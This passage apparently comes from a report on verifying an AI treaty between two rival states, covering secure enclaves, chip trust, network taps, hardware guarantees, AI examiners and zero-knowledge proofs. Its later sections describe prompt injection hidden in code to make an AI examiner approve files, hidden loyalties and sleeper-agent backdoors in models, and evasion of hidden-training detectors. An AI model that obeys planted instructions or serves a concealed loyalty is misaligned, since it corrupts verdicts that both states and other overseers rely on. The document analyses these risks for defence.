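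Attackers do not always need to touch the machine. Gloria Z lists several attacks that used only software. Some caused a processor to reveal protected memory, and one altered the processor's voltage to cause errors that exposed a key. Vendors could patch these flaws, but only after somebody had found them, and a state that discovered one might keep it secret.

### Hidden work beside an honest enclave

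Even a flawless enclave attests only to its own contents. The same server can start a second enclave, and neither can monitor the other. State B could therefore give State A a genuine attestation for every declared job and still use part of the data centre for undeclared work.

Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If State B hides 1% of the capacity, the hidden part performs

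10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations a second.

MIRI's draft treaty has a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The hidden part would reach it in

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. (Gloria Z rounds this to 100.) Real training never uses a chip's full speed. At 40% of it, State B would need about 290 days. But a data centre with ten times as many chips would need only a tenth of the time.

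To keep hidden work running at full speed for a whole year below 10²⁴ operations, State A would have to account for all but about 0.32% of the capacity, or 32 of the 10,000 chips. A meter that measured the building's electricity to within 2% could not detect a share that small.

State A could combine several imperfect signals. Training and ordinary use produce different patterns of power use and network traffic. An inspector could demand a quick calculation that needs the weights a chip is supposed to be holding. A chip whose memory was full of something else would have to fetch them and would answer late. Re-running a random sample of declared jobs would show whether State B had exaggerated them to cover for hidden ones. State B would find it harder to cheat because it would have to keep all these signals consistent. However, Gloria Z knows of no settled design that would account for everything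 even in a single known data centre.

This gap limits what State A can infer from the registered model's score, because the unaccounted chips could be training or running a model that State B never registered. The gap does not affect the score itself.

### Which secrets an enclave can protect today

Gloria Z largely agrees with Harack, who thinks current enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. Gloria Z considers both their secrecy and the reliability of their reports "unacceptably vulnerable" in a treaty between states, but thinks most of the flaws can be fixed.

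Harack and Gloria Z differ mainly on the remedy. Harack proposes a neutral data centre, while Gloria Z puts more hope in open chip designs that anyone can inspect and in commercial demand for private AI. That demand should produce better software and more experienced reviewers. But Gloria Z also notes that a company gains little by defending its product against a determined state, and Intel's and AMD's replies to TEE.fail support this.

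An enclave is good enough now for testing a company's commercial model on an evaluator's unpublished questions. A leak would cost money or spoil a benchmark, and both sides have reputations and contracts to protect. A national institute could probably also use an enclave to test a domestic company's model with moderately sensitive questions, as long as the company did not host the machine or verify its attestations.

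No current enclave can adequately protect State B's most advanced weights or State A's most dangerous questions about weapons. Placing listed chips in a jointly guarded building would deal with the cheapest attacks, but both states would still depend on the vendor's keys and on the absence of undiscovered flaws. For now, the two states should run the check only with questions and a model whose theft they could tolerate.

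## Hardware that two rival states could both accept

Guards and seals can stop State B from tampering with a chip once it is in the building, but cannot show what the manufacturer put inside it. The two states therefore need either hardware that both can trust or a way to use machines that only one of them trusts.

### Why inspectors cannot clear a finished chip

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip, has 208 billion transistors. Inspectors can photograph a chip under an electron microscope, but they have to grind away each layer to see the next. Harack and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that they know of no way to image a chip of this kind without destroying it, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors would therefore have to destroy the chips they examine and assume that the rest match.

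Destroying a random sample is useful if State B would have to alter many chips to cheat. But a single altered chip may be enough to steal data from a whole group of chips that work together. If one chip in 10,000 is altered, destroying a random 100 has only a 1% chance of finding it.

Even destructive inspection can miss a change. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues studied microscope images of four chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Designers build such chips from a library of standard blocks, each of which performs a small piece of logic. All four libraries contained blocks that do opposite things but look the same in the images, and the problem was worst in the 28-nanometre chip. Designers can avoid the lookalikes if they plan ahead, and more expensive imaging might tell some of them apart, but current AI chips have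 much smaller features.

Cankaya also cites researchers who sabotaged a circuit without altering its layout, by changing only the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. A software update cannot fix this kind of flaw.

The alternative is to watch the chip being made. Inspectors from both states would have to observe its design in Nvidia's offices and its production in the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Harack and colleagues expect the companies and their governments to resist, because the inspectors would see trade secrets that keep those companies ahead.

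### Who holds the root key

A vendor uses its root key to sign the certificates for its chips' keys, so anyone who holds the root key can forge a report from a chip that doesn't exist. They can generate a pair of keys on a laptop, sign a certificate certifying the keys as a genuine chip's, and use them to sign a report containing whatever hashes State A expects. The report passes all of State A's checks because every signature is valid. The holder might be the vendor, a thief, or a government that can give the vendor secret orders.

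Something similar has happened with websites. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates to vouch for websites' keys, and created more than 500 false ones. Someone used a false certificate for Google to spy on roughly 300,000 internet users, most of them in Iran. Browser makers later began to require public logs of certificates, so that companies such as Google can notice any they never requested.

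Chipmakers could publish such a log too, and State A could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips sold. The two states could also split the root key so that neither government nor the vendor could sign certificates alone. Neither measure would help against someone who extracts a genuine chip's own key, as researchers did with enclaves in 2025.

### How Beijing and Washington see each other's chips

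On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and said American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown as mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that the chip had one, and its security chief wrote a few days later that Nvidia's chips contained no kill switches or spyware.

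Nvidia could not have proved this even by handing over its design files, because Beijing would still have had to confirm that the chips matched them. Beijing also had some grounds for suspicion. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and the White House's AI plan that July recommended exploring such features. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Trackers in shipments are different from backdoors in chips, but the report is unlikely to have reassured the Chinese regulator.

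The United States distrusts Chinese chips in turn. From December 2027, US law will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from several Chinese companies, including SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker.

China also has its own standards for trusted hardware. Most personal computers sold elsewhere contain a Trusted Platform Module, a small security component that follows an international specification. Chinese standards instead describe a Trusted Cryptography Module, which uses algorithms approved by the Chinese authorities. Hygon, a Chinese company that licensed processor designs from AMD, sells processors whose enclaves support those algorithms and rely on Hygon's certificates. The international specification already allows the Chinese algorithms, so they are a minor obstacle. Finding a root key that neither government could control would be much harder.

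### Open designs and very old chips

One way to help rival states accept the same hardware is to publish its design. In 2019, Google and several partners announced OpenTitan, an open design for a chip that serves as a root of trust. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open design for a block inside a larger chip. The block measures the first software the chip loads and signs reports about it.

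Both states can read these designs line by line, but the factory might build a chip that doesn't match them. Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated their hidden change on Ibex, an open processor design that OpenTitan also uses. Caliptra has a further weakness, because its open block sits among billions of transistors whose design is secret and which might interfere with it.

The two states could instead make a simple chip together in an older factory. The chip's features would be large enough to photograph, and the manufacturing process would involve fewer secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest this for parts that do not need top speed, such as sensors and network equipment.

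Nuclear researchers Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an experimental information barrier around the 6502, a processor that went on sale in 1975 and was used in the Apple II. It has about 3,500 transistors, which hobbyists have mapped from photographs. The people who made these chips decades ago could not have planned to sabotage a future warhead inspection.

A 6502 could compare two verdicts, but it is too slow to run State B's model. Producing one token with 500 billion weights takes about a trillion arithmetic operations. At 300,000 instructions a second, the chip would need more than a month per token, even if each operation took only one instruction. Simple chips can therefore control what leaves the room, but running the model requires hardware that nobody can fully inspect.

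### A guarantee processor beside every AI chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding a small trusted computer, called a "guarantee processor", to each AI chip. This processor would have an open design and share a sealed case with the chip and its memory, where it would monitor all the data and instructions going in and out. It could sign a claim such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train" without giving the exact number. If somebody opened the case, a separate circuit would wipe the keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

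The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. The rules might be set by the chip's owner or by a group of states, in which case the processor would accept a new rule only if enough of those states had signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that different kinds of update could require different signatures.

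Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might require a software update every three months, say, and otherwise stop the AI chip. If the quorum required both states to sign each update, State A could shut down all of State B's AI chips by refusing to sign for three months. Beijing accused Nvidia of having such a power. The two states could let chips keep running under the old rules when no update arrives, but known security flaws would then go unfixed. A better arrangement would let a panel that includes other countries approve security fixes, and require both states' signatures only for new rules.

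Petrie and Aarne point out that if a state only wants evidence about past work, the chip's case has to reveal tampering but need not disable the chip. A promise about future work is harder to secure, because State B could openly break the case and keep using the chip.

The main drawback is how long this would take. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the processor to all leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started in December 2026, the older chips would stop being useful for advanced AI between 2030 and 2034.

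Retrofitting a guarantee processor would be faster than building one into the AI chip. One promising option is to replace the network card through which the chip exchanges data with other machines. The processor could then check that traffic without relying on the AI chip's own reports of its work. But an attacker could separate a retrofitted part from the chip more easily than a built-in one.

These guarantees reduce how much the two states must take on trust, but both would still have to believe that millions of guarantee processors match the open design and that no laboratory can open the case undetected.

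### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues propose running the most sensitive checks in a neutral data centre, so that the two states would have fewer machines to inspect and guard closely. State B's data centre would still need inspection, because the commitments come from there. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave the neutral data centre unless both states agreed. Each state might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the memory inside if it feared an attack.

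They think construction could begin immediately, but they know of no public solution to some of the security problems. Few if any organisations can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable intelligence services, and admitting two rival teams of inspectors makes that harder.

The neutral building also needs chips from somewhere. If both states' secrets went into one enclave, they would again depend on its vendor.

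### Checking State B's model without a shared chip

Cankaya's design for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoids that dependence. He advises researchers to stop trying to make advanced processors that two rivals can trust. Each state would rely on its own machines instead, and the machines would check one another. A question from one of State B's users would pass through the system like this:

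1. **A network tap copies the traffic.** State A's tap sits on each link between State B's AI servers and the outside world. It sees the question arrive and the answer leave, mixed in with everything else on the link.

2. **The tap sends State A only hashes.** It hashes the traffic in groups of packets without interpreting their contents. Its logic is fixed, so nobody can reprogram it. It sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Both states record when each hash arrives.

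3. **State B checks what the tap sent.** State B receives a copy of the tap's output and recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic. If the tap added anything, the two would differ.

4. **State B keeps the traffic and writes a manifest.** The manifest is a list of which hashes belong to which job. State B can give State A a version with general labels such as "answer to a question" or "file download".

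5. **State A challenges a random sample.** Days or years later, it sends its chosen hashes over a one-way link into a sealed room at State B's data centre.

6. **State B supplies the data behind those hashes.** It adds whatever the machines need to repeat the computation exactly, including the weights, the software versions and the number of requests the chip was processing together.

7. **Three machines repeat the work.** State B trusts one, State A trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Their makers use different suppliers and, as far as possible, different software. Each machine checks the hashes, runs the model again and applies the agreed rule.

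8. **The machines compare their verdicts.** If all three agree, the verdict goes to both states. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

State B fails outright if it cannot produce data that matches a challenged hash. A different answer from the model is more ambiguous, because the cause could be a false manifest or a technical fault.

Under this rule, State A can be sure that no favourable verdict is released unless its own machine produces the same verdict, and State B can be sure of the same for unfavourable ones. The third machine is useful mainly when the other two produce different verdicts, because its result suggests which of them is wrong.

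Each machine is a small cluster in which a simple, carefully built computer gives the work to fast AI chips. The computer sends the chips the inputs but withholds the answer that State B claimed, so a sabotaged chip cannot just repeat that answer. State A could therefore use AI chips from a supplier it distrusts.

The sealed room has to protect both sides' secrets. State A's machine handles State B's weights, and if the three machines also ran the weapons test, State B's machine would receive State A's questions. Neither state could let the other take its own machine home afterwards.

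### Splitters, one-way links and the claim about inspection

Cankaya argues that the two states need to jointly inspect only the parts that control where information can go, and that none of these contains a processor. Optical fibre carries data as pulses of light. The simplest kind of splitter is two fibres whose glass cores are fused so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. Inspectors can examine the joint under a microscope and, if that is not enough, remove a splitter without warning and take it apart in a laboratory.

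A one-way link has a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards. State B can add splitters to watch for any signal in the forbidden direction.

The tap contains digital logic, but only State A has to trust it, because State B can check every bit the tap sends. Cankaya adds in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap can be simple enough to inspect physically if it only collects evidence and other machines do the harder analysis.

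Hashing a packet's contents does not cover its header, which contains addresses and other numbers. State B's servers could choose some of these numbers to spell out a message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that overwrites those numbers with random ones. Neither state can be allowed to pick the random numbers alone, because it could hide a message in them too.

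Each state commits to a number, and then both reveal their numbers. The gateway compares the two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If State A chose 1011 and State B chose 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one state chose its number at random.

The claim about inspection holds for the digital equipment, but Cankaya accepts that the surroundings need joint inspection too. A server could send signals by radio, by sound or through its power cable. At State B's ordinary servers, Cankaya would accept such hidden channels if they carried less than about a thousand bits a second. The sealed room needs much stricter protection, and he has not yet settled how to supply it with electricity safely.

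### How much could still slip past the taps

State B might use spare chips for forbidden work and hide the results in ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is by far the largest remaining leak. Because of rounding, a check that re-runs the model has to tolerate small differences. State B could exploit that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel would carry

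0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits a second.

In the worst case, with every chip busy and State B controlling every answer, a secretly trained model with 500 billion 16-bit weights could leave the building in less than three days.

State B could also fake breakdowns and encode a message in the moment each answer stops. At normal failure rates, this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

Reproducing each answer exactly, including the rounding, fixes the larger leak. Cankaya has written software that does this for a model with 4 billion weights, but he has not optimised it for speed. The three machines also need exact reproduction, because their answers would otherwise differ even when nobody had cheated.

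*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* presents a related design that also needs no shared hardware. State B has to show that a compliant computation predicts randomly chosen outputs well. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the outputs can carry.

Nobody has yet tested Cankaya and colleagues' gateway in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at the higher speed, so closing the gap looks like an engineering problem.

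### What Amodo and Lucid Computing have tried

Amodo, an engineering company, is working on several of the missing parts. It has compared types of network tap by their reliability, the delay they add and the light they use up. An even splitter sends half the light down each branch, and the fastest links may not work with that much less light. Amodo is studying whether splitters work at the speeds used between AI chips. If they do, taps could monitor traffic inside a data centre as well as at its edge.

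Amodo has also run early experiments on wiping memory in a way that a verifier can check. In the version Cankaya describes, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data that can't be compressed, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If State B had kept something else in that memory, it would have to fetch the missing pieces from another server and would answer late, because fetching them takes one or two microseconds and reading local memory takes about 0.1. Filling the main memory of a group of AI servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's in this way.

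Lucid Computing, a startup, has worked on the narrower problem of verifying a chip's location. Its approach combines a signed report from the chip with the time signals take to reach servers in known places. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 200 kilometres away. This could help enforce export controls, but knowing where State B's chips are does not reveal what they are computing.

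Location checks also depend on the keys inside the chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract those keys and use them to answer the checks from elsewhere. They propose identifying each chip by its physical peculiarities instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but those tests don't show how well it would work on a hundred thousand chips.

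### Cost, time and untested parts

| Design | What both states must trust | Cost | Time | Main thing still to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open or older chips | The factory, or their ability to inspect the chips | Small for simple chips; unknown for advanced ones | Designs exist; joint production would probably take years | Joint supervision of a factory |
| Flexible guarantees | The guarantee processor and its case | Probably tolerable at 1–2% of the data centre's cost, or 20% with strong political support | 3.7–7.9 years in new chips; less for retrofits | A case that resists a state's best laboratories |
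| Neutral data centre | The building, its guards and the machines inside | No reliable estimate | Work could start now; a secure version might take a few years | Security under joint inspection |
| No shared chip | Splitters, one-way links and sealed rooms | Target below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% | A few months for a demonstration; perhaps longer than the weeks or months Cankaya wants for deployment | A full system at normal speed |

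The percentages are the designers' targets or guesses, not prices from a supplier. Cankaya and colleagues give a more concrete estimate for a demonstration without a shared chip. They expect it to take a small team of engineers a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time.

That demonstration is the best place to start because it is cheap and a failure would be informative. Flexible guarantees are worth researching for the chips of the 2030s, but State A and State B cannot wait for them. A neutral data centre suits the design with no shared chip, because the three machines could be housed there as easily as in State B's building.

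### Where the neutral building could stand

Cankaya would rather keep the sealed room inside State B's data centre, so that State B's data never leaves, even in encrypted form. But twenty data centres would mean twenty rooms to guard, and a leak from any of them could be serious. A single neutral building would be easier to protect, although State B would have to send its weights abroad.

The two checks on State B's model could take place in different countries. Re-running the sampled requests exposes none of State A's secrets, so it makes sense to do that on State B's territory. The weapons test also involves State A's questions, so it should take place in a neutral country.

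A neutral host also needs reliable electricity, a legal system that can protect the building much as a host country protects an embassy, and the ability to import both states' machines. Harack and colleagues doubt that hosting would bring a country much power, and suggest placing centres in several countries so that no host could demand concessions by threatening to close its centre.

The building could be small. Cankaya thinks three racks of servers might be enough to do the checking. A modern rack with 72 of Nvidia's chips uses roughly 120 kilowatts, so three would need about 360 kilowatts.

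The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent for the guards. Under it, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched what left it. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams stayed through the collapse of the Soviet Union and left in 2001.

At the neutral data centre, the host country's police could guard the outer fence without entering. The inner door would have two locks, with each state holding the key to one, and nobody would go near the machines without guards from both states and a third country. Cameras would cover the doors and cables but not the screens.

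The right to wipe the machines needs its own rule, since State B could use it to stop a test it expected to fail. A wipe destroys only copies of State B's weights and State A's questions, so the joint commission could record any wipe as "No result" and schedule another test within days, with fresh questions.

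## Using an AI model as the examiner

Some of the checks that State A and State B need take judgement, unlike comparing two hashes. Someone has to decide whether State A's secret questions are really about weapons, and whether the serving code that State B wants to hide does anything it shouldn't. A person could read the material and decide, but would remember it afterwards. Some researchers would instead have a language model read the secret files, answer one agreed question and then lose everything it had read, so that no person would learn more than the answer.

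### Trusted capable model environments

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement a "trusted capable model environment" and illustrates it with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer. The millionaires agree on a model, such as Google's Gemma, and on a prompt that tells it to answer "first" if the first number is bigger and "second" otherwise. They also agree that the model may receive only two whole numbers and may reply only with one of those two words. Each millionaire then enters a balance, and a filter blocks any other reply.

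A one-line program would do this better, but a model can carry out checks that nobody knows how to write as a program. In another example from the paper, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data unsafely. The regulator and the owner approve a model and a prompt, and the model reads the company's code and can answer only yes or no. State A and State B could do the same with the weapons test, using a prompt such as "Are at least 95 of these 100 questions about the agreed subjects?"

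An AI examiner has to retain nothing it reads, the data has to flow only along routes that both sides can check, and the model has to be capable and trustworthy. The first condition is the easiest to meet, because running a model does not change its weights and the secrets exist only in working memory. Shumailov and colleagues point out that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips cannot guarantee by themselves that this memory is cleared, so the operator would have to switch them off and on between jobs. An enclave can control much of the data flow.

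Models' limited capability was a serious obstacle in early 2025. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether colourings of a thousand small networks were valid, meaning that no two linked points shared a colour. It judged 35% correctly and recognised 14% of the valid colourings. Models have improved enormously since then, but it is still relevant that Gemini succeeded more often when it wrote a program to check the colouring. If a program can answer a question exactly, the states should use the program.

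The guarantee is also weaker than a cryptographic one, which rests on a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Confidence in a model rests on how it has behaved so far. Shumailov and colleagues think this is partly unavoidable, because a question in ordinary language may not have a meaning exact enough to prove anything about.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe what they call the first working implementation. They found that a model inside an enclave can still reveal secrets in its answers. They trained their model to resist requests to repeat sensitive text, and added a monitor that rewords any reply that still reveals some. These defences reduced performance on other tasks by less than 6 percentage points. They are necessary because the model replies in sentences. Two rival states can forbid such replies.

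### Agentic Witnessing

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, does forbid sentences. This is the examiner with four possible replies that Cankaya cites. If State B's code were the secret, an examination would go like this:

1. State B hashes every file and gives the examiner a signed list of the hashes, so it cannot change a file halfway through.
2. The examiner starts inside an enclave, and both states check its attestation.
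3. State A's own AI model breaks a broad question into narrow ones and sends them one at a time, choosing each in light of the previous answer.
4. For each question, the examiner can list, open and search State B's files, up to a limit of perhaps 50 requests.
5. It replies "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a simple filter blocks anything else. A limit of 40 questions caps the disclosure at 80 bits.
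6. The examiner and State B's computer both sign a running hash of everything the examiner requested and saw. State A receives the signed verdict. The examiner encrypts its reasoning so that only State B can read it.

Rowstron tested this on 21 computer science papers whose code is public, treating the code as secret. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and covered five broad questions. The first two were whether the code did what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. Of the 42 answers to these two questions, 37 were yes. Rowstron inspected the other five and judged them correct. One project's files lacked the main parts of the system its paper described. When Rowstron paired the code with a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were no.

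The examiner also reported that Rowstron's own code did not yet limit the number of questions, although an early draft of the paper described such limits. Someone could write a program to check for that omission, but only after thinking of it.

The other three questions were more subjective: whether the code seemed complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. None of them referred to the paper, so supplying the wrong paper should have made no difference. Yet 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed, including 8 of the 21 about cryptography. Rowstron's figure of less than 20% fits only if the total includes all 105 answers. Rowstron thinks the changed verdicts were mostly borderline, but borderline cases are the ones two rival states would argue about.

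As a further check, Rowstron gave a coding tool, Gemini CLI, full access to the papers and code. It agreed with every answer to the first two questions and disagreed with 11 of the other 63. But both systems relied on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so they may have made the same mistakes.

The experiment provides little evidence about secrecy. Rowstron emulated the enclave on an ordinary processor, and Gemini processed the files on Google's servers, which State B could not allow. Running a smaller model entirely inside the enclave would keep the files there, but Rowstron did not evaluate one on the 21 projects and expects it to reason less well.

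### Inspector agents that read machine records

An AI examiner can also study what State B's chips are doing. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, who gave Anthropic's Claude chip telemetry, meaning measurements of power use, temperature, memory, clock speed and activity. Claude classified the work as either training or running a model, estimated the model's size, and reported its confidence and the signals it had relied on. This could help State A look for hidden training without seeing any weights, but it would need assurance that State B had not falsified the measurements.

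Cankaya gives no error rate for the demonstration. A study of a conventional classifier, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, gives some idea of the difficulty. Its researchers alternated between improving the classifier and trying to evade it, using 20 families of evasion strategies on nine types of chip. The classifier was 98.2% accurate at recognising training across all the workloads, but only 43–87% accurate in harder cases, where random guessing would score 50% if the cases were balanced.

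### Whose model both states would accept

Each government has shown interest in AI for arms control, but mostly in its own systems. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the Biological Weapons Convention. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could help members interpret information, but could not create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

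That April, the China Institute of Atomic Energy had published its own system for distinguishing real warheads from decoys. According to The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025), it builds on a protocol that Chinese and American scientists jointly proposed. But its developers had to train and test it on sensitive nuclear data, including real warhead specifications, so a foreign government could hardly check what the system had learned.

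Dong's objection to American evaluation systems would also apply to a closed model from an American company, and Washington would object just as much to a closed Chinese one. An open model is easier to accept because both states can download it, hash it and test it for as long as they like. But State B could use that access to try thousands of versions of its files in private until one got a favourable verdict, then submit that version.

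Each state might prefer to bring its own examiner. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in two-party arms-control agreements, the parties inspected each other. The states could release a verdict only when both models agreed, as the MIRI design does with its redundant machines. This check works well for arithmetic, where honest machines should get the same answer. On matters of judgement, honest models will often disagree, and Rowstron's examiner did not always agree with itself, so a mismatch would not suggest cheating.

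Adding more models helps less than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a paper by Guneet Kohli whose title sums up the problem: nine judges, two effective votes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula puts the number of independent judges they are worth at

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

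With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is 2.

The best candidate is probably one open model that both states have tested thoroughly. Each would run an identical copy on its own machine with the same settings and random numbers, so the verdicts should match exactly, and a mismatch would again be a reason to investigate. Both states would also need people able to vet the model. After a workshop on AI treaty verification, Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that mainland China had almost nobody working on the subject. The Safe AI Forum's November 2026 report has Chinese co-authors, which suggests that this is starting to change.

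### Checking for hidden loyalties

Whoever trained the examiner could have taught it to favour one side. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as an objective that favours a particular actor and takes effect only under a private condition. Auditors who can only question the model may miss it. Models with no such loyalty also sometimes gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts, so a suspicious answer is weak evidence of one. The sleeper-agent experiments showed that a hidden behaviour can survive later safety training.

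The states can at least test for obvious favouritism. They could give the model the same files twice, labelled once as State A's and once as State B's, and see whether the verdict changes. Before a real examination, a simple program could remove names, comments and anything else that identifies the owner. None of this would expose a trigger that nobody thought to look for. More thoroughly, the states could train the examiner together, using code and data that both had approved, but that would be slow, and the result would probably be less capable than the best existing models.

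A disloyal examiner could still give a false verdict, but the filter prevents it from leaking more information than the agreed replies allow.

### When the files contain instructions

A language model receives its instructions and its evidence as text, and can confuse the two. State B could use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in its code for the examiner to report no problems. Rowstron does not think the system can keep such text away from the examiner, which has to read the files.

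Rowstron relies on deterrence instead. State B has to plant the text before the examination starts, so the signed record contains evidence of what it did. But only State B can read that record, so State A would need a right to have it opened in a sealed room. Even then, a state that gained a decisive advantage from a false verdict might not mind being found out a year later.

Rowstron also suggests that the verifier ask the examiner whether it has seen any signs of an attack. If the attack has already worked, the answer may be false too. It would be safer to have a separate copy of the model search the files for instructions, and to remove comments and other text the code does not need. The states could also approve several models and pick one at random after State B has committed to its files. State B would then have to prepare text that fools all of them. Baker and colleagues similarly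 suggest, for verification systems in general, letting the public vet some details while keeping others confidential.

State A might also hide an instruction in its test questions to get the examiner to approve a list full of school-level chemistry, so the same precautions should apply to State A's files.

### Measuring the error rate

The joint commission could build a set of test cases with known answers, some containing a planted violation and some clean. As with sampling State B's requests, 300 clean cases without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the true false-alarm rate is below about 1%. The cases with planted violations would give a similar upper limit on the rate of missed violations.

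A false-alarm rate of 1% could still be far too high. Suppose the examiner looks for forbidden uses in 100,000 of State B's requests, and one request in a thousand breaks the rule. If it catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 90 real violations and 999 innocent requests. Only about one alarm in twelve would be genuine, and State B could plausibly dismiss the real ones as errors too. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. He asks only that the examiner be likely enough to catch a cheat and rarely accuse anyone wrongly.

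These figures hold only for cases like those in the collection, and State B would choose its files to be unlike them. During the trials, State B's specialists should therefore try to get violations past the examiner, and State A's should try to get it to flag clean files. The commission should repeat the trials whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

### Compared with a person and a fixed program

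| | Human inspector | Fixed program | AI examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Can notice things nobody asked about | Applies only the rules it contains | Can follow leads through unfamiliar files, but answers only the agreed question |
| Memory | Remembers what they saw | None once the machine is wiped | None once the machine is wiped |
| What the states can show in advance | Training, career and results in trials, but not intentions | How it handles every permitted input, if it is short enough to analyse | Its exact weights and its results in trials, but not how it will handle new files |
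| Main way to defeat it | Bribe or threaten the inspector | Break the rule in a way the program does not cover | Plant instructions, exploit a hidden loyalty or find files it misjudges |

Baker and colleagues see the same advantages in AI examiners, which can adapt their tests as they go and whose memory the states can wipe. But they think it is unclear when such examiners will be capable and reliable enough. Scher and Thiergart likewise think a mutually trusted AI system would be very useful for checking complicated claims, but only if AI technology develops favourably. AI Frontiers favours sending in human inspectors now rather than waiting for AI examiners.

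AI models have become much more capable since those two reports appeared, so ability is less of an obstacle. Trust has not grown as quickly, because hidden loyalties are no easier to find in a more capable model. For now, an AI examiner is better suited to flagging what needs a closer look than to giving the final verdict. Anthropic is similarly cautious with Clio, a tool that summarises how customers use Claude. According to Cankaya, the company deliberately does not connect Clio's findings to automated enforcement.

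State A and State B should use a fixed program to grade answers to any weapons question that has a definite answer. The AI examiner could read State A's full list of questions and the code State B wants to hide, so that no person has to read either in full. The commission's human examiners would read only the items it flagged and a few randomly chosen items it passed.

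## Replacing the intermediary with cryptographic proof

A human inspector, a sealed machine and an AI examiner all have to handle State B's weights to test the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, State B runs the model on its own computers and sends State A the answer with a proof that the registered weights produced it. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) addresses a similar case, in which law enforcement officers question a company's model and need to know that nobody tampered with its replies, but the company treats the weights as its property.

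### How State B would prove an answer

1. **State B commits to its weights.** An ordinary hash of the file is not enough, because State B must later prove facts about individual weights without showing them. It therefore publishes a second commitment designed for this, and the examiners confirm once that both cover the same weights.

2. **The two states agree on a circuit.** A circuit is the model's computation written as equations between whole numbers. Multiplication and addition translate directly. For functions such as the exponential, the states agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and State B proves that every pair it used is in the table.

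3. **State B runs the model and keeps every intermediate number.** This record is far larger than the model. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one small fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, roughly 200 times the size of the weights. It fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

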